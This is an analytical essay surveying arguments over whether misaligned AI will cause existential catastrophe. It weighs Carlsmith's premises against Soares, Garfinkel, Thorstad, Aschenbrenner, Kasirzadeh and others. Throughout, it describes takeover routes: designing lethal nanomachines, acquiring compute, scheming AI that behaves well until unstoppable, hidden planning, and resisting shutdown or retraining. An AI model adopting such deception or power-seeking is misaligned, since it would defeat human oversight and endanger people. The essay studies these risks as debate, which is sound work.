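| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive, unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
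| The deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares thought 77% was a bit too low, partly because some catastrophes, such as those that follow an unintentional deployment, wouldn't fit the premises. When he multiplied his estimates for all six of Carlsmith's original premises, he got 69%. He suspected the lower total reflected the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages.

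Most of his hope came from the possibility of having more time than he expected. If the systems become feasible by 2070, his numbers imply only about a 10% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Timing explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith, though. If Carlsmith adopted the 85% and kept his own other two numbers, his total would rise only to 6%.

Soares thinks catastrophe is likely if alignment is merely too hard to solve between when the first team gets a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. It doesn't have to be the hardest technical problem people have ever faced. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to a programmer hoping that new code won't have bugs.

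He also expects people to deploy systems that look unsafe. In one of his scenarios, an AI draws up plans to kill everyone, and the developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although others warn that this will only hide the problem. In another, a government is already recklessly using a copy of the code, so the developers decide that releasing their own system is less risky. He expects the future to resemble the bungling in *Catch-22* more than the soldiers' dutiful pursuit of a clear mission in *Saving Private Ryan*.

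Carlsmith replied that the head of an AI company who saw a literal plan to kill everyone would react much more strongly. He expects developers to spend years working with gradually improving systems and learning from limited releases that they can withdraw. He also thinks that some kinds of incompetence, such as excessive fear of new technology, could help.

Soares gives the last premise 95% partly because of what he thinks a superintelligence could do. He imagines it designing microscopic machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream and kill everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle is the intelligence needed to design them, since living cells already contain molecular factories, and an AI could earn money online and hire people to do the laboratory work. Carlsmith finds takeover stories harder to tell without such technology, engineered biology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares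 thinks those abilities, along with others nobody has thought of, would easily be enough.

The estimate also depends on his pessimism about warning shots, which are harmful but recoverable incidents that could prompt people to act in time. He thinks AI is unlikely to spend long in the narrow range of ability where it can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone, because small improvements in thinking can have large effects. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI improves that much in a weekend, there may be no recoverable disaster to learn from.

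Carlsmith objected that technologies often start out weak and improve gradually. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only hundreds of feet. But he found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He was also considering revising his estimate for disempowerment, because systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often also be able to disempower humanity.

The narrow band makes Soares's 95% estimate depend more on rapid progress than the claim in the book's title does. If progress were slow, dangerous systems might stay within the band for years, and his argument would then depend on people responding badly to the incidents those systems caused.

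He does expect them to respond badly. His main example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risks. He predicted that even this wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though he thinks the research has dubious benefits and only a handful of academics defend it. AI, by contrast, has enormous businesses behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions.

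Carlsmith then imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before an extreme effort, such as turning off the internet, brought it under control. He thought nations might respond with research bans and threats to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he thinks the band of AI capability that would produce one is too narrow for it to happen. Harms worries that a warning shot could make the danger worse. He thinks that after an attack with an AI-made bioweapon, governments would be more likely to shut down civilian research and race each other with state projects.

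Soares also argues that the calculation should start from what survival requires. He gives three example conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance that all three hold is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the approach helpful but denied that survival strictly requires all three. For instance, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, so the chance of survival could be well above 22.5%.

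### How humanity reaches a safe state

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks avoiding one disaster isn't enough. He wants people to ask how to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, much as board-game players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. One way might be for the leading developers to agree to slow down, use safe AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research in the extra time.

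If one developer's system fails to take over, another developer can still build one that succeeds. This is easy to miss in Carlsmith's premises, which lead readers to ask whether a particular system, or group of systems, would disempower humanity. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a system that permanently disempowers humanity, humanity would have a 90% chance of getting through one year but only a 13% chance of getting through 20. These numbers are invented, and a constant risk may be too pessimistic because people could learn from failures and improve their defences. Still, humanity becomes safe only if the annual risk falls close to zero and stays there.

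Lifland thinks this could justify very high probabilities for some premises, even though these feel overconfident. His own estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 35% to 40%. One can therefore accept his complaint without thinking that catastrophe is more likely than not.

Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that asking about a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal.

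### What human evolution shows about AI training

The most disputed part of the book's case is its analogy between AI training and human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and early humans did reproduce. But people now use contraception, and few men are eager to donate sperm, even though they could have hundreds of children that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an informal online poll, which asked people whether they would pay a dollar for a "shady superbeing" to give a million children one of their chromosomes each. Genetically, this is equivalent to having about 21,739 children, yet nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't a representative sample and some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

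On their account, evolution gave people drives, such as a liking for sex, that led to children in ancestral conditions. New technology then let people satisfy those drives without having children. AI training also rewards behaviour, so it may produce drives that lead to good behaviour now but different behaviour once the system has more options.

Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at 2.6%, thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training misses important differences. Nobody guided evolution, whereas developers can decide what they want and train an AI in many environments to check that it behaves well in all of them. Evolution also selected for fitness, never for explicitly caring about fitness. If it had selected for that, he thinks, we would presumably care about fitness. He adds that training already produces AI systems that rarely slip up in their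 training environments, while animals don't consistently maximise fitness even in the environments they evolved in.

Harms accepts that having intelligent designers who can check, anticipate and adapt is an important difference, but he doubts that AI companies will make good enough use of it. He imagines a digital copy of a human mind that edits itself until it wants only to accumulate money by working as an accountant. He thinks almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it for such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. Developers may fail to train an AI for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

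He allows that training on human feedback may be more direct than natural selection, but he thinks the two are very similar because reinforcement learning also selects for what a system does and not directly for what it believes. He suggests that politeness, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material and telling people what they want to hear could each play the role that liking sex plays in humans. Each can accompany good behaviour in training, but none would be a good ultimate goal. He thinks it is unfair to compare AI systems' better record in training with that of animals, because animals live in much messier environments.

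Human evolution shows that selecting for behaviour can produce intelligent agents whose aims differ from what was selected for, and that the difference may become obvious only when they gain new abilities. So good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good goals. But we can't infer from one case how often this will happen, especially when developers are trying to prevent it. Carlsmith made a similar point to Soares, saying that he didn't find evolution especially strong evidence about how hard the problem is to avoid when people try intelligently.

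Bentham's Bulldog therefore has a good objection to using the analogy as evidence that failure is nearly certain. But he hasn't shown that developers will succeed, because they need to know what to test for and may not be able to tell whether a system's motives have changed. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison that may be closer to AI training. Breeders choose the traits they want, which natural selection can't do, but they still have to select by what they can observe.

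Harms's reply shows that misaligned goals remain a serious possibility even with intelligent designers. To show that they are nearly certain, he would also need to establish that companies won't prepare their systems for the situations that matter, and that good behaviour won't carry over to those situations by itself. He argues for both claims, but the evolution analogy can't establish either. The analogy therefore gives little support to a figure as high as Soares's 95% for the alignment premise. That figure depends much more on Soares's expectation that developers will have too little time and use it badly.

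## The view that at least one step is very unlikely

Soares finds no step in Carlsmith's argument very unlikely. A sceptic needs to find only one such step, but sceptics disagree about which it is. Some doubt that AI will keep getting smarter fast enough or that it will seek power, while others think people would stop it. Several gave their reasons when Open Philanthropy asked them to review Carlsmith's report.

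### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. Thorstad disputes the common expectation that AI systems will then quickly improve themselves until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans.

An intelligence explosion requires very fast growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Many defenders of the idea therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad warns that fast growth often stops. A 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026,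 but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He doesn't think better researchers can remove this problem, because AI researchers would also use up the easy discoveries.

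In a toy calculation where each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. If each gain is instead 90% of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level. But if each gain is 99% of the one before, intelligence still passes 1,000 times the starting level after about 125 generations and levels off near 17,000 times. These numbers are invented, and intelligence has no agreed unit, but the calculation shows that the outcome depends on how fast returns diminish. We can't infer that rate for AI research from Thorstad's examples.

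More effort can also compensate for research problems getting harder. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put far more money and labour into research. Thorstad takes this as a warning, since such spending can't grow forever. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can draw the opposite lesson, because AI systems that do research could supply the extra labour. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

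His argument about bottlenecks is a better answer to the hope of unlimited artificial labour. If one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the other nine-tenths a hundredfold makes the whole process only 9.2 times as fast. Software may improve very quickly, but people or machines still have to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity.

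Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invited defenders to produce measures that grow exponentially. They can now point to some, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, but they would still have to show that the growth will continue for many more orders of magnitude.

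The philosopher David Chalmers argues that it could last, because a more intelligent designer will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. As evidence, he contrasts Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

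Thorstad makes a good case against confidence in an intelligence explosion, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on one. Thorstad says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes a "hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection is therefore stronger against Soares's claim that AI would pass quickly through the stage at which its failures are recoverable. Thorstad again argued against the singularity in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, and called for attention to present problems such as poverty, disease and authoritarianism.

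### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world at the pace of earlier technologies. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people never had to treat as a separate species. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

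Their view of timing comes from research on how inventions spread. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products. A large language model is a method, for example, while an AI code editor is a product. People adopt the product and then gradually change how they work. He sees a big gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model can't show whether products built on it are useful. If he is right, test scores could rise rapidly while the economy changes slowly, which would give people time to notice problems and respond.

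*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give AI. Unlike electricity, an AI system could make plans, and one that could hack computers or earn money might gain influence even if hospitals and banks were slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against a rapid handover of the economy than against a takeover by a system that acts on its own.

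They haven't abandoned this view either. An update to *AI as Normal Technology* announces a companion guide from September 2025, and they plan to expand the paper into a book. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a conversation in which Kapoor would present the same thesis.

### Understanding a system well enough to build it

David Wallace, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspects that people won't be able to build systems that plan and understand power until they also understand what gives such systems their goals. He doubts that developers will teach systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the knowledge needed to build the dangerous systems would also help make them safe.

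One reply, found in Carlsmith's report, is that developers using current machine learning can often create a system that does a task, such as predicting text, long before they understand how it does it. If they can reach superintelligence this way, they won't need the understanding that Wallace expects them to have. His suspicion is more plausible if present methods stall and progress requires a new theory of how minds work.

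Wallace's total is low, at 2%, mostly because he gives only a 10% chance that the systems in question will be feasible by 2070. If he raised that to Carlsmith's 65% and kept his other numbers, his total would be about 11%, higher than Carlsmith's original 5%. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that he also signed a 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He evidently doesn't think a low probability makes the danger negligible.

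### Training a system not to seek power

In his review in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel gives a 15% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He puts the overall chance of existential catastrophe at 0.4%.

Garfinkel is wary of describing AI systems by their "objectives" at all. A couch potato might play video games, do a few errands and sometimes think about going to the gym. This person makes plans and understands power but shows no sign of wanting to rule the world. Garfinkel doubts that a small change to their wants would turn them into a conqueror, because he sees no delicate balance among those wants. We would think that building such a person required one if we described them as a set of objectives that each push as hard as possible, like thousands of rockets strapped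 to an object so that it stays still.

Carlsmith replies that even a couch potato will seek power if doing so is easy enough, just as most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. Developers also want a system that outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion, and those abilities might make taking power much easier. But Carlsmith admits that many excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine scientific ability growing without much more desire for power.

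Garfinkel then separates misalignment from power-seeking. Suppose developers train a system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked as fire exits. The training environment contains many kinds of violence but only one fire exit. In a new building, the system still avoids violence but walks through a fire exit. It is misaligned because it does something its developers tried to prevent, but it isn't seeking power. Carlsmith finds the example useful and concedes that the usual argument may be needlessly roundabout. Developers may not have to get every objective right if they can focus on removing the tendency to seek power.

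The usefulness of an action doesn't tell us how hard it is to train a system not to take it. Garfinkel illustrates this with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning the engine on is useful for nearly every goal about where the car should go. But if trainers penalise the car whenever it starts its engine, it will soon learn to stay still. Giving the car many more possible speeds makes the engine even more useful, but doesn't make it any harder to train the car to stay still.

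A real AI could do harm in many ways, and its training won't include all of them. But Garfinkel thinks it would take an enormous failure of generalisation for a system punished for every kind of coercion to end up conquering the world. To turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror, trainers would have to repeatedly reward the many clumsier kinds of bad behaviour in between. He thinks it is an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash, which happens unless engineers take great care, or like exploding trousers, which nobody makes by mistake.

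He also distrusts the comparison with human evolution, because evolution and AI training reward different behavior. Violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors reproduce, so it isn't surprising that people sometimes seek power. AI training would almost never reward murder, and it could regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. Even with their violent history, most people find some acts unthinkable, however useful they might be.

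Carlsmith says one of his main sources of optimism is the hope that AI systems can be trained not to seek power. He worries most about good behaviour that has a bad cause. A science AI might acquire the objective of learning as much as possible, realise that harming people now would get it caught, and behave well until nobody could stop it. Trainers would then reward the good behaviour and strengthen the scheme behind it. Training against particular acts might also leave a system willing to do similar ones, so that a system trained never to kill people freezes them instead. And trainers can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want AI systems to learn useful information and keep working.

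Carlsmith accepts that the deception story is fairly specific, and says he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. Garfinkel's argument works well for behaviour that trainers can see, but is less reassuring about plans that a system makes internally. Garfinkel agrees that hidden planning might raise the risk substantially. He was unsure whether planning would emerge by itself in large networks, and thought the best evidence of it would be models that did dramatically better when given more time to think. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, now show this improvement.

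### Wanting power and taking it at any cost

Even people who accept that power helps with most goals may doubt that AI systems would take it by force. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that arguments for instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
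3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 100 points, and seizing control would raise its chance of finishing from 60% to 90%. Seizing control would then gain it 30 points on average. If the AI also cares about people, so that it would lose 50 points by disempowering them, it won't seize control, but if it would lose only 10 points, it will. Power is equally useful for the task in both cases, so we can't predict what the AI will do from the usefulness of power alone.

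Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a superintelligent agent that divides resources among regions of the universe to maximise their total value by its own standards. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will prefer to drain that region's resources whenever it can get more value by using them elsewhere. This result is frightening if we live in such a region, but it doesn't show whether a real AI would be indifferent to ours.

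Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that any desirable reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, has many undesirable variants. Thorstad objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who choose the function. He argues that it shows at most that designers should use some judgment, and leaves open what will happen when they do. He adds that models of AI catastrophe often describe an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but with a mind too simple to represent reasons against doing so. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack moral understanding or motivation must argue for that claim.

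A result by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also supports this view. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an AI's designers, we can expect it to pursue only a few things, and world domination isn't one of them. They are keeping its options open, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

A defender can answer that even this short list gives a system reasons to resist retraining and shutdown, which people would need in order to correct it. But the theorems don't establish a preference strong enough to cause a catastrophe. A system with a weak preference for staying on might only complain, while a catastrophe requires one that will fight or deceive people for as long as necessary.

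Defenders can also cite Bostrom's point that a machine might know what is moral without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad accepts that this is possible, but asks for evidence that it is likely. That is a fair request, and it means instrumental convergence supports the case less than it first appears to, because defenders must also show that training will leave AI systems with too little concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares try to show this by arguing that training produces accidental drives.

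Thorstad's own probabilities are much lower than these objections justify. In a review of Carlsmith's report, he gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, and his six probabilities multiply to about one in five million. Flaws in the argument that AI will seek power don't prove that it won't, so to justify a figure as low as 0.1%, he would need positive evidence that training will keep AI from seeking power.

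### Rivals, cyber defence and missiles

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts much of the case that Garfinkel and Thorstad reject. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he agrees with Carlsmith's estimates for incentives, alignment difficulty and trillion-dollar failures, but he thinks people would then bring the AI under control. He gives disempowerment a probability of 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure.

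He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His example is China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and probably seeks power, yet hasn't taken over the world. A dangerous AI would also have rivals. Narrow systems would defend computers against hacking. American and Chinese military AIs would have instructions to fight each other, so a joint takeover would require them all to fail in the same way and then cooperate. If a system still got loose, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips, and missiles could destroy its data centres. After a bad scare, governments might ban the dangerous systems while researchers used safer AI to solve the alignment problem.

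He expects governments to act because they are usually too cautious about new technology. In the pandemic, the US suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, although the first to do so might have been months ahead of everyone else.

Carlsmith replies that rivalry among AI systems needn't protect people. Humans constantly compete with one another, yet chimpanzees still have no say over what happens to them. He imagines a world of evenly matched AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them rules the world, but people no longer have any influence over it. The systems wouldn't have to coordinate for this to happen, because if nobody has worked out how to build aligned systems, everyone's systems will be misaligned.

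Carlsmith thinks Aschenbrenner's defences would be temporary. To make one misaligned system defeat another, people would have to give it more resources and freedom, which would make it more dangerous. Destroying data centres might not be enough, because a trained system could pose a threat with much less computing power than it took to train. It could also buy or steal computing power, or persuade people to provide it. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that people would gradually give deceptive AI control of every military, but Carlsmith expects AI systems to take much of their power without anyone's permission.

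Temporary defences could be enough if people used the time well. Aschenbrenner expects dangerous planners to arrive considerably later than other very capable AI, which would give researchers better tools and more experience. Carlsmith agrees that help from earlier systems is one of the main ways things could go well, and that bargaining between people and many moderately powerful AIs is reassuring. They disagree about whether people could keep up for long enough. Aschenbrenner would, however, expect disaster if AI ability suddenly exploded or if many systems deceived people over many years. He described these as his views as of about July 2021, so they are weak evidence of what he would think about present systems.

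He also doubts that disempowerment would always be a catastrophe. People would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so he thinks any AI they failed to stop would probably be only slightly misaligned. For example, an AI that maximised economic output might neglect opera but otherwise leave people well off. Carlsmith thinks people would usually lose because they couldn't stop the AI, however much they wanted to. He also expects that even a good proxy for human welfare would diverge from it if a very powerful system pursued the proxy to the limit.

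Other reviewers add reasons for confidence in people. One thinks Carlsmith's comparison with climate change is misleading, because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build advanced AI, which should make AI easier to regulate. The same reviewer expects warning shots to prevent most trillion-dollar failures, though Soares is pessimistic about such warnings. Another reviewer, Levinstein, wants more attention given to the advantages people would have besides intelligence.

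A group of superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the report for the forecasting company Good Judgment and doubted nearly the same steps as Aschenbrenner. By May 2023 their combined estimates for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty were all higher than Carlsmith's. But they gave only a 25% chance that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5% chance that failures of that size would grow into permanent human disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

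Carlsmith wrote that the arguments in their reviews hadn't moved him much, although their numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He suggested that successful forecasters might be better at weighing familiar considerations, a skill that their written reasons might not reveal. That is a reason to take their estimates seriously even without a decisive argument, but it is weaker for forecasts over several decades than over a year or two, since few of their long-range forecasts can be checked yet.

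### Doubts that don't add up

All these sceptics think that people who predict catastrophe move too easily from what could happen to what probably will. Most of them also expect ordinary processes, such as product testing, competition and regulation, to remain effective with advanced AI. But they disagree about what that AI will be like.

Wallace is hopeful because he doubts that anyone will teach AI its goals through crude training data, and Garfinkel because he thinks training with human feedback could make AI systems reject violence. If Wallace is right about how developers will build these systems, Garfinkel's toy car is a poor guide to them. Thorstad's bank example relies on agents with moral scruples, whereas Aschenbrenner compares misaligned AI to power-hungry states and relies on rivals to restrain it. His argument also requires plenty of very capable AI on the human side, but Narayanan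 and Kapoor expect powerful tools to spread slowly through society. Slow adoption could leave hospitals and power grids without the cyber defences he counts on.

Multiplying the lowest estimates from different sceptics is therefore a mistake. A sceptic who learned that the earlier steps had happened might have to abandon the view of AI behind their low estimate for the next step. Wallace's 10% for feasibility, the usual 80% for incentives, Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty and the superforecasters' 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three steps multiply to about 0.006%, or one in 17,000. That is far below the totals of Wallace, Garfinkel and the superforecasters.

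## The view that no single takeover is needed

Showing that one step is very unlikely makes unlikely only the routes to catastrophe that depend on it. Some writers think the three-link model leaves out important routes. If they are right, an accurate estimate of its three links would give only a lower bound on the risk from AI, and an estimate that was too high might exceed the total risk.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause. Misalignment risks, the only kind the three-link model covers, come from AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want. Misuse risks come from people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes economies, politics and other large systems, even if no single AI system behaves badly.

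### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, destroys humanity or its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller harms gradually weakens society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She thinks most writers on existential risk have considered only the first. Toby Ord, for example, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

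Her account of how harms accumulate comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A failure in one part can grow as it spreads to others, and may push the whole system past a threshold. For example, one failed power station can overload its neighbours. Harms can also reinforce themselves. If a government increases surveillance and its citizens resist, it may respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

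Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of size 10. Each year, harms from AI reduce that capacity by 1, and repairs restore 0.8. After 30 years the society can absorb only a shock of size 4, so a shock of size 5, which it would once have survived, now destroys it. If repairs restored 1 each year, the capacity would stay at 10 however long the harms continued. The hypothesis therefore depends on damage outpacing repair for a long time.

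Kasirzadeh illustrates this view with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

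None of this has destroyed civilisation. The collapse then happens in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts cut off essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to help restore order.
4. AI systems make more errors in the chaotic conditions, and the errors spread to healthcare and communications.
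5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in this story is large. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for almost any society. The story also ends in war and dysfunction without explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

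She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Interconnection explains how damage could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. A global collapse would leave no unaffected society to help the others, which would make recovery harder, though not impossible.

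Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity makes her model more realistic, and she calls for simulations and the kind of monitoring that financial regulators do. Both proposals are sensible, but we can't tell how much the accumulative route adds to the three-link total until someone builds and tests such simulations.

### Losing influence while the economy grows

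Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that doesn't need a collapse. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

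Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work more cheaply, most workers would lose that income unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale. Companies would then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

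States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. That need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it limited even dictators, who couldn't function without some public cooperation. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

The argument about culture is less obvious. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies would then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

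No AI system has to seize power for any of this to happen. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to faster rivals that let AI decide. People will also put less effort into learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes those people easier to replace. Each of these choices can be reasonable for whoever makes it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the first an enormous loss of human potential and think the second could end in extinction.

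This route doesn't need the second link, since it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. An obedient AI manager still replaces a human one, and an obedient AI lobbyist still helps its employer weaken labour laws. The authors therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. But their argument still needs something close to the first link, because people would remain necessary and keep some influence if AI could outcompete them in only a few kinds of work.

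### Christiano's two endings

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) published an early version of these ideas in *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He tells one story that ends with a "whimper" and another that ends with a "bang".

The gradual catastrophe, or "whimper", happens because AI is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the machine can check whether he did, but it's harder to teach one to help Bob work out whether he should. Likewise, an AI that runs a police force might learn to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix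 without more AI, which has the same flaw. People keep getting richer for some time, so they may never agree that things have gone wrong.

In the other story, training produces some systems that seek influence but behave well while they are weak, like the science AI that worries Carlsmith. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack starts a cascade of failures in automated systems, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary breakdown mainly because these systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

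Both stories describe what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want, so they keep the second link but drop the assumption that one system plans and carries out a takeover. The stories may also be less peaceful than they sound. A commenter on the post pointed out that AI systems with badly chosen goals could still end up controlling armies that people couldn't defeat.

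### People who supply the plans

AI with no plans of its own could also contribute to a catastrophe if people supplied the planning. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion and military analysis but never chooses a goal. The agency's staff would decide which governments to infiltrate, when to act and when to hide. If they succeeded, they might gain lasting power over everyone else. This route requires advanced capability but not the other two properties in Carlsmith's definition of dangerous systems, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

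It matters whether the agency's staff or its AI does the planning, even though the two considered together plan in either case. Staff have to communicate with one another, which gives investigators something to detect, and they can direct only so many AI systems at once. Governments also have long experience of deterring and arresting people. However, AI that leaves the planning to staff might arrive earlier because it needs fewer abilities, unless companies develop planning at about the same time as its other abilities.

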